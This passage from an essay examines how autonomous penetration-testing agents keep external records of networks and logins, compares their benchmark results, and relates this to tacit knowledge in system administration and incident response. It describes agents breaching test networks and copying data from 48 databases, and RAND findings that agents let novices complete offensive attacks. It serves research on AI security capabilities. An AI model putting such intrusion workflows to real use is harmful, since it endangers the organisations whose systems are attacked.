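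Incalmo keeps its record of machines, services and logins in a database, which a conventional program updates by reading each tool's output when the tool finishes. The language model plans in broad tasks, such as scanning a network, and queries the database when it needs a fact. A separate service uses the database to work out which machines the agent could reach next. *Perry* (2025), a framework for experiments with decoys, has a similar service that defenders can also use to anticipate an attacker's next steps.

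Intentest, the system that Wang and colleagues built, stores a graph of facts and intentions. A fact is something the agent has verified, and an intention is a proposed line of investigation. If an investigation succeeds, it adds new facts to the graph. The system rejects any intention that doesn't start from at least one fact, which makes it harder for the agent to act on something the model has imagined.

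*Thinking in Graphs* (Dos Santos, 2026) describes ChainGraph, an ordinary coding agent connected to a graph database. ChainGraph stores raw tool output in files, each with a hash (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file). The graph holds the findings and the links between them, such as which weakness makes a step possible or which step yields a password. The agent can then query the database to check whether any chain of links leads to its goal.

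Some systems also leave the choice of action to software outside the model. Wang and colleagues describe one, CheckMate, in which a classical planner keeps track of the facts and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The planner uses written rules about what each action requires and changes.

### One login, from discovery to use

Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo on a network modelled on the one breached at the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The agent got into one web server, which was a dead end, and then into another, where a search program found login details in plain text. At that point they were a few words among a lot of other output, and nothing about the web server itself made them important.

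Incalmo stored the login details in its database, where its route-finding service could use them. Claude Sonnet 4's plan was to try them on the company's databases, and the agent eventually copied data from all 48. By then, an agent that relied on its context window might have lost the login or had trouble finding it among file listings.

The record can mislead the agent at each of these stages. The entry itself may be wrong. According to Wang and colleagues, VulnBot, a system whose agents share notes in plain text, sometimes recorded a stage as successful when it had only worked out how to do it. Decoys are harder to guard against. PentestGPT v2 gives its highest confidence score to logins that work, but a decoy can accept a login too, and Deng and colleagues, who built the system, acknowledge that the agent can't tell a convincing decoy from a real service. The hashes in ChainGraph don't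 help here, because they show only that nobody has altered the output since the agent saved it, not that the output was true.

An entry can also go out of date. Suppose that users must change their passwords every 90 days and that the agent finds a password at a random point in this cycle. Nine days later, there is a

$$\frac{9}{90} = 10\%$$

chance that it no longer works. PentestGPT v2 puts a time on every entry, so the agent can see that the password is nine days old. To get from there to 10%, it also has to know how often people change passwords. In Intentest, facts never change once the agent has verified them. That suits the competition challenges in its tests, but it would cause trouble in an office. ChainGraph can be out of date even about its own contents, because some of its analyses run on a snapshot of the graph, which the agent has to rebuild after adding new links.

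Finally, the agent may fail to use an entry that is correct and current. Somma, Großpointner and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, gave agents a shared graph of a small network of simulated robots. DeepSeek-V3.2 found all six machines but usually failed to identify the robots' control service, even though the scan results contained the evidence for it. VulnBot once collected a long list of settings that included the secret it was looking for, then left the secret out of its summary. On another task, it mistook its own computer for the target and searched that instead.

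### Agents with and without a record

All of these projects report better results with the external record, but they changed other things at the same time:

| System | Without its record | With its record | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 5 of 11 easy and medium targets (GPT-4 alone) | 8 of 11 | Separate model sessions for planning, writing commands and condensing output |
| Incalmo | 3 of 40 networks (best rival system) | 37 of 40 | Conventional programs carried out the planned tasks |
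| Intentest | 44.1% of challenges (VulnBot) | 88.2% | The whole scaffold |
| Somma and colleagues' shared graph | 0 of 5 runs reached the final goal (rival system) | 5 of 5 with the best model | Ready-made scripts for robot software |
| ChainGraph | About 3,500 tokens to answer one question | About 54 tokens | No test of whether agents succeed more often |

*PentestGPT* tries to isolate the effect of the tree by removing the module that maintained it. The system then completed only 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version. This was worse than GPT-4 with no scaffold, so the figure can't reflect the value of the tree alone. The remaining modules were still adding text to the conversation, with nothing to organise it.

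Much of the gap between 3 and 37 networks, the most striking in the table, probably has little to do with memory. Between 47% and 90% of the rival system's actions were irrelevant to the attack, and it often got the relevant commands wrong. When Singer and colleagues had language models carry out Incalmo's tasks in place of the conventional programs, the models did badly. The tests also had no defenders and used only known weaknesses.

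Every system in the Intentest comparison used the same language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so differences between models can't explain the gap in success rates. The percentages correspond to 30 and 15 successes on 34 challenges. Wang and colleagues say they couldn't remove the graph without rebuilding the whole system, so they instead removed the part that suggests the next step based on past attacks. Without it, the agent solved the same challenges but needed an average of 11 rounds per success, up from 7. The suggestions therefore save time, but this test doesn't measure what the graph contributes. VulnBot also keeps notes, so the comparison with it is between two kinds of memory.

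In Somma and colleagues' tests, a better record did not make up for the weaknesses of weaker models. DeepSeek-V3.2 identified the control service in one of five runs with the shared graph and two of five with the rival system.

The ChainGraph figures come from a single query on a graph of 48 items that dos Santos prepared in advance. He argues that the commonly assumed inability of language models to chain weaknesses together is really a context window limit, and that a graph turns chaining into a database operation. The database reliably finds the chain once the links have been entered correctly, but he describes getting an agent to enter them from raw tool output as the main unsolved problem.

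The best evidence that a record helps comes from PentestGPT v2. Deng and colleagues built it up in stages with GPT-5.2, adding the memory system last:

| Test | Before adding memory | After |
|---|---|---|
| Web-security tasks solved | 77% | 85% |
| Machines taken over, out of 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Company network, machines taken over out of 5 | 3 | 4 |

Here the model and the tools stayed the same. The gains are modest, and two of them are one machine each. But on the company network, the full system took over the same four machines in all three trials, and Deng and colleagues attribute the takeover of the fourth to logins the agent had kept from earlier stages.

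### Whether stronger models still need help

Deng, who also led the work on the original PentestGPT, argues in his later paper that many features of such scaffolds, including PentestGPT's summaries, compensated for weaknesses that would soon disappear as models improved. The five systems in the study solved between 27% and 39% of the web tasks with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The best system solved 44% more tasks than the worst with GPT-4o, but only 22.5% more with GPT-5.

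In percentage points, the gap shrank only from 12 to 9. With GPT-5.2, four of the five systems were still 9 to 11 points apart. On the 13 machines, Deng and colleagues report that the range narrowed from 4–6 to 7–8, but those ranges leave out a specialised system that stayed at 4. Stronger models clearly raised most of the scores, but the evidence that they made the choice of scaffold unimportant is weaker.

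Evidence from TerminalWorld, a benchmark built from recorded terminal sessions, is consistent with Deng's argument. Chu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in four scaffolds, and it solved between 45.0% and 62.5% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold. Some of the difference came from tasks that failed to start, and without those the range was 57.3% to 64.8%. The cost per solved task varied much more, from $0.51 to $4.12, and the most expensive scaffold had the lowest success rate.

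These runs averaged only about 17 to 22 turns, so the agents had fairly little to keep track of. A typical PentestGPT v2 run on the company network took 234 calls to the model. Memory should matter more in a run that long, and the results are consistent with that, although memory also helped on web tasks that typically took 12 calls.

Techniques for fitting a long session into a small context window will probably become less useful as windows grow. A structured record also has uses that don't depend on window size, since several agents can share it, a person can check it, and it survives if the session crashes. It may also matter more as tasks get longer. Deng and colleagues note that human testers connect findings from sessions weeks apart, which their system can't do.

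### Is the record part of a world model?

It isn't obvious whether an agent knows what a network looks like if that information is in its database but no longer in its language model. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers discussed a similar case in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks. They did not extend this to every written fact, but Otto always has the notebook with him, can easily find things in it and trusts it automatically.

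A scaffold that puts the relevant facts into every prompt meets these conditions fairly well, but a notes file that the agent seldom opens does not.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied that using a tool regularly doesn't make it part of your mind, and that the marks in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people interpret them. Robert Rupert objected that human memory has features notebooks lack. For example, people remember a word better if they came up with it themselves. Rupert finds it simpler to say that Otto has a poor memory and a useful tool.

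This dispute matters less than it might seem for what an agent can do, because a world model can be useful whether it is inside the language model or outside it. But a record doesn't predict anything by itself. Otto's notebook contains the address, but he has to know that walking down the street will get him there. In POMDP notation, an accurate record supplies the current state $s$, while a prediction also requires the transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$. For the nine-day-old password, the record includes its age but not the chance that it has stopped working.

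Some external tools contain part of $T$. Incalmo's route-finding service uses the rule that a working login and an open connection give access to a machine, and a classical planner has a list of such rules. These are small, explicit world models, reliable as long as the rules cover the situation. Wang and colleagues warn that planners get stuck when a target behaves in a way no rule covers. The agent must then rely on the language model's own expectations or try the action and see what happens.

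This suggests a partial answer to Marcus, who traced illegal chess moves to the lack of a stable record of the board. A scaffold can store the board, and a simple program can reject illegal moves. The combined system would then have the lasting, updatable record that his definition of a world model requires. It might still play badly, because choosing a good move means predicting how the opponent will reply.

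### Recording physical state

A robot can also keep notes outside the model. GPT-6 Astra sometimes lost track of having left a refrigerator open, and a scaffold could store that fact in a few bytes. Such notes take little storage in either domain, but the domains differ in what it takes to record a fact and keep the record correct.

Software produces much of its own record, since version control or a database log can save each change as it happens. In a kitchen, someone has to measure the state before recording it, and a camera may not show that a plate is soapy. Even for robots, Somma and colleagues' graph recorded addresses, services and message channels, all of which the agents could obtain by sending queries. Recording how worn a robot's grip is would require a sensor or an inspection.

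Companies can narrow the gap by paying to record much of their physical state as text, as a warehouse does when it puts barcodes on its boxes and scanners at its doors. The record stays accurate as long as nobody moves a box without scanning it. An operator's list of servers depends on the same kind of discipline, which an intruder can't impose. A well-run warehouse may therefore have a better record of its boxes than an intruder can keep of a network whose owner has started changing the passwords.

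## What human operators know that is not written down

An agent's record holds only what somebody has written down or what a query returns, and experienced operators often know more. For example, an operator may remember that one old server must start before the others, although no document mentions it. If digital work depends heavily on such knowledge, an agent that can read every file may still lack much of the model it needs.

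### Polanyi and Collins on tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what a skilled person knows how to do but has not written down and may be unable to state. Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a cyclist can keep their balance with no idea, or even a wrong idea, of how they do it. Recognising things can work the same way. Medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but they learn to diagnose by practising on patients. Polanyi also cited an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of the syllables with an electric shock. The subjects began to anticipate the shocks, but when questioned they named the wrong syllables.

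The sociologist Harry Collins thought that the term covered several different things. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides it into three kinds, shown here with possible examples from operations:

| Kind | Why people have not stated it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | They are keeping it secret, or don't realise that someone else needs it | Which server has to start first |
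| Somatic | It is a skill of the body | Fast typing |
| Collective | It comes from belonging to a social group | How much risk colleagues will accept in an emergency |

Relational knowledge is easy to write down, at least a bit at a time. Collins thinks somatic knowledge could also be made explicit in principle, but he sees no way to do this for collective knowledge. Until someone states a piece of relational knowledge, a newcomer has to spend time with the person who has it, so it feels just like the other kinds. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Russian measurement of sapphire that scientists elsewhere took years to repeat. Personal contact between the scientists was important, but Collins also suggests that a small addition to published reports would help others repeat such experiments.

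Software environments clearly demand less somatic knowledge, the kind held in the body, than the physical world does. A person loading a dishwasher relies on it constantly, and a robot has to acquire something equivalent. Administrators seldom touch the machines they manage, so a software agent can mostly do without it.

### Administrators at work

In the early 2000s, researchers visited large corporate data centres in the United States to find out what system administrators do all day. They followed 12 administrators over 25 days, asked them to think aloud, and recorded about 200 hours of video. One administrator also kept a diary for ten months, in which meetings made up 23% of the tasks and troubleshooting only 11%.

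*Distributed Cognition and Joint Activity in Computer-System Administration* analyses a two-and-a-half-hour episode from this fieldwork, which involved eight people. An administrator was setting up a web server outside the company's firewall that had to work with a server inside it that checked users' identities. The setup failed, and the only clue was a message that the web server could not connect. The administrator thought a setting labelled "port" was for messages from the web server to the inner server, but it was for messages in the other direction, which the firewall blocked.

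His colleagues suggested commands by phone and chat, but most of them knew only what he told them. He ignored or misread evidence that contradicted his understanding, so they formed the same wrong model. The colleague who eventually found the mistake had separate access to the systems. About 90% of the troubleshooting time went on communication between people, and only 9% on using the computer.

The administrator did not know how the systems were connected, and a simple diagram might have saved hours. An agent with permission to read the settings of both servers and the firewall would have had all the relevant facts, but it might still have misread the label. Several copies of the agent sharing one set of notes could then have repeated the mistake, as his colleagues did.

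In another episode, two database administrators were rehearsing a procedure on a test server when a script stopped halfway because of a missing semicolon. They tried one risky command after another to delete a faulty table that they believed the script had already created, but the table did not exist. Even experts can hold false beliefs about a system when they could query it for the correct answer.

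### Engineers with different models of the same system

In March 2017, about 20 people met in New York to compare how their organisations dealt with computer failures. Most were engineers from IBM, the online marketplace Etsy and the stock exchange IEX. Researchers from Ohio State University led the discussion. The group's report, *Winter storm STELLA* by SNAFUcatchers, is named after the storm that stranded some of them there.

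The report points out that engineers never see running software directly. They see text and graphs on a screen and infer the rest from their mental models, which differ from person to person and quickly go out of date. The report also quotes Woods' theorem, a maxim based on experience rather than mathematical proof: as a system grows more complex, any one person's model of it rapidly becomes less accurate.

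In one of the three cases at the workshop, engineers wanted to set up a single test server and changed the installation instructions to use the newest version of Apache, a program that serves web pages. They didn't expect this to affect other machines. But an automatic process that checked the instructions every ten minutes began installing the new version on several hundred servers, where it failed to start. Some of the monitoring tools also depended on Apache, so the engineers lost part of their view of the system while trying to repair it. The site survived because the update process was broken on a few servers, which went on running the old version.

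An engineer who knew every official setting would have predicted that those few servers would fail too. Predicting the outcome correctly required knowing about two mistakes, one in the new instructions and one on the servers that ignored them. Both mistakes were in the machines, so an agent could in principle have found them, but it would have needed a reason to look.

In another case, even simple commands took minutes to finish. An auditing program recorded every command the engineers typed, and each command had to wait while this program tried to write to a blocked log. The engineers' attempts to investigate therefore added to the problem, and they did not consider the log-processing program causing the blockage until late.

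The companies chose these cases themselves, and surprising failures make better stories than routine ones, so the workshop cannot show how often incomplete models cause trouble. It does show that people can run large systems without a complete model. The engineers began with fragments, formed hypotheses and revised their models as they went. One participant said their collective skill lay in updating their model efficiently, not in having a good one to begin with.

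Hochstein (2026), an engineer who responds to outages, writes in *Dear researchers* that nobody understands the whole system, because separate teams own its parts. He discusses an April 2026 outage at the social network Bluesky. A new internal service was sending requests that each contained 15,000 to 20,000 items, and every item opened its own network connection. The machine ran out of port numbers, which distinguish connections from the same address, and other failures followed. Engineers ended the outage before they found the underlying cause, by having the program pick a random local address for each connection, which gave it many more combinations of address and port. Meanwhile, the company's status page had wrongly blamed an outside supplier.

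Agents that repair a system after a wrong diagnosis are doing something human experts also do. Hochstein distinguishes debugging, which aims to find and permanently fix the cause, from incident response, which aims to get the service working again as soon as possible. Incident response can work with a less accurate model, as long as the temporary fix does no harm.

### An hour at Etsy

In *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, Allspaw (2015) examined how engineers reasoned during an outage at Etsy in December 2014, in the holiday shopping season. Eight engineers worked on the outage. Allspaw used process tracing, which reconstructs what people knew and thought at each moment. He drew on chat transcripts, records of the graphs the engineers opened, the times of code changes, and interviews in which the engineers looked back at these materials.

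A summary of the thesis, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), gives the main events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:06 PM | Reports arrive that the homepage is showing generic items in place of personalised ones |
| 1:18 PM | An engineer notices that a request used to fill the sidebar has become very slow |
| 1:32 PM | The team traces the errors to a single shop, which has closed |
| 1:36 PM | They discover that a post on the company blog links to this shop |
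| 2:00 to 2:15 PM | They turn the sidebar back on without its blog section |

Etsy's software normally kept copies of shop data to avoid fetching the data again for every visitor. It did not keep a copy of the error message for a missing shop, so every view of the homepage triggered a new request. The closed shop belonged to an employee who had written the blog post.

The engineers discussed five hypotheses, and Allspaw identified three rules of thumb behind their diagnosis. They first looked for a recent change to the software that might explain the problem. When they found none, they widened the search to anything they could think of. They favoured whichever direction came to mind most easily, which happened when the symptoms resembled a recent event or a difficult past one. Their fourth rule, for repairs, was to trust a colleague's review of a change more than automated tests, and twice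 they went ahead before the tests had finished.

At least part of this expertise was relational, since Allspaw wrote it down and any language model can now read it. The rule about past events is harder to follow because it requires a memory of what happened at that company. Companies keep reports on earlier failures, but a workshop participant joked that such a library was a "write-only memory", meaning that people add reports but don't read them. An agent could read the whole library in an afternoon, but it would learn less than the engineers who were there, because the reports tend to focus on technical details and leave out matters such as staffing and pressure from managers.

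### Studies of security analysts

Researchers have also tried to write down what security analysts know. In *Achieving cyber defense situational awareness*, D'Amico, Whitley and colleagues (2005) interviewed and observed 41 analysts in seven organisations, in industry and the US Department of Defense. They used cognitive task analysis, which breaks a job into the decisions it involves and the information each decision needs, and described the results as workflows. In *A multi-phase network situational awareness cognitive task analysis*, Erbacher, Frincke and colleagues (2010) likewise diagrammed the work from what analysts and managers told them.

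A new analyst can learn from a workflow to check whether an unusual connection is legitimate, but not which connections are usual on a particular network. An agent that had read every published workflow would lack this knowledge too.

### Experience that agents did not need

Two studies by the research organisation RAND suggest that agents trained on text no longer struggle with self-contained hacking challenges. If hacking depended mainly on experience that nobody can put into words, they should still struggle.

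*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026. All of them attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish, half with access to AI chatbots and half without. The differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. On the easiest attack, the chatbots raised completion by an estimated 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anybody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

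Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, as of April 2026:

| | People with 2025 chatbots | Agents in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | All solved |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour for each challenge |
| Human contribution | Carried out the attack | Simple instructions, and restarting the agent's work when a program hung |

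The agents used less than $20 of computing for all the challenges combined. In at least one run, a model saved time by building on what another model had already done to the target.

The agents used newer models and could run commands themselves, and half of the people with chatbots had run into refusals, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed. One likely factor is a problem Polanyi described in teaching, that instructions always leave a gap the pupil has to bridge by their own effort. A chatbot could tell a novice what to type, but the novice still had to recognise when the result looked wrong. An agent sees the result itself and can try again within seconds.

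Puzzle contests for students have also become much easier. *You Can Now Get the Right Answer Without Building the Skill* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median time to a first solution of a hard challenge in Carnegie Mellon University's 2026 competition was five minutes. But in another 2026 contest, the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team, although 17 of the top 25 teams included agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. The company that ran that contest sells security training, so it has an interest in concluding that human skill still matters.

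### Why puzzles need less local knowledge

The designer of a puzzle wants strangers to be able to solve it, so a fair puzzle contains everything they need beyond general knowledge. The goal is also fixed, and finding the hidden flag confirms success. A live organisation was not designed for strangers, and some of what matters may be known to only one person, who may be unavailable.

Suppose that an agent guarding a network sees somebody copy the entire customer database to an outside address at two o'clock on a Sunday morning. In a puzzle, this is almost certainly the attack. In a company, it may be a weekly backup. If the backup runs 52 times a year and a theft that looks identical happens once in ten years, the probability that any one such transfer is a theft is

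$$\frac{1}{52 \times 10 + 1} \approx 0.2\%$$

An agent that doesn't know about the backup may cut it off every week. A single sentence from a colleague would prevent this. Information of this kind helped the AI defender in Khanna's test once somebody had written it down.

A fault can also affect some users and not others. Hochstein notes that companies often give their own employees new features before anyone else, so a fault that every employee can reproduce may affect no customers. In that case, an agent that tested the service from an employee's account would observe the fault correctly but overestimate how serious it was.

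### What agents can use in place of experience

Human experts rely on experience partly because they read slowly and can try only a few things in an hour. An agent has different limits. Imagine a fault with 200 equally likely causes. An experienced engineer can narrow these to five and needs ten minutes to check each one. An agent with no such experience has to consider all 200 but can check one every ten seconds. With $n$ equally likely causes, it takes $(n+1)/2$ checks on average to find the right one:

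| | Average number of checks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 3 | 30 minutes |
| Agent | 100.5 | About 17 minutes |

The agent finishes first even though its model of the fault is much worse. But if every check requires restarting a service that customers are using, the engineer interrupts them three times and the agent about a hundred times. The agent's speed makes up for its lack of experience only where trials use few resources and do no harm, as in RAND's challenges.

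Wide reading can replace some experience too, though the value of such reading is disputed. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) argues that new knowledge forms mostly in conversation within closed groups of experts, where language models cannot follow it. In an earlier study, Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that challenged the standard way of detecting the waves. One called it professionally done, but they all decided not to pursue it, for reasons such as never having heard of the author or the journal. Someone with only the text would have found it hard to reach the same judgement.

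Collins and Thorne also discuss a trick version of a famous probability puzzle, which ChatGPT failed in 2023 and language models solved a year or so later. They attribute the improvement to new human writing about the puzzle, not to better reasoning. That may be true of a published puzzle, but new human writing can't explain how GPT-6 Astra found software flaws that nobody had reported.

Their argument is stronger for knowledge that belongs to one organisation, though much of the conversation there is written. All the companies at the New York workshop used chat during failures and kept the messages, so an agent with permission could read them. It would still miss what people said in person, which nobody routinely recorded.

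Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that it can, using the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, which concerns the causal structure behind a system's behaviour. Collins holds that collective knowledge requires taking part in social life, so a model could meet Davies's definition and still lack collective knowledge. In practice, this lack matters most when deciding how much risk is acceptable. The Etsy engineers twice skipped the end of their automated tests, which was reasonable only because of the season, the size of the problem and the agreement of colleagues who would share the consequences.

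An agent that is unsure about such a decision can ask, but the people who know the answer are often busy with the repair. SNAFUcatchers describe the same difficulty with human newcomers, who need explanations before they can help. Hochstein adds that AI diagnosis tools are sometimes right and sometimes far off, with little in their output to show which, so engineers have one more uncertain signal to interpret.

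An intruder's agent can do without much of the knowledge that makes a veteran operator valuable. It usually cannot ask anyone which risks the company would accept or whether a fault affects paying customers, but it needs to know these things only if the intruder wants to stay hidden or cause a particular kind of damage.
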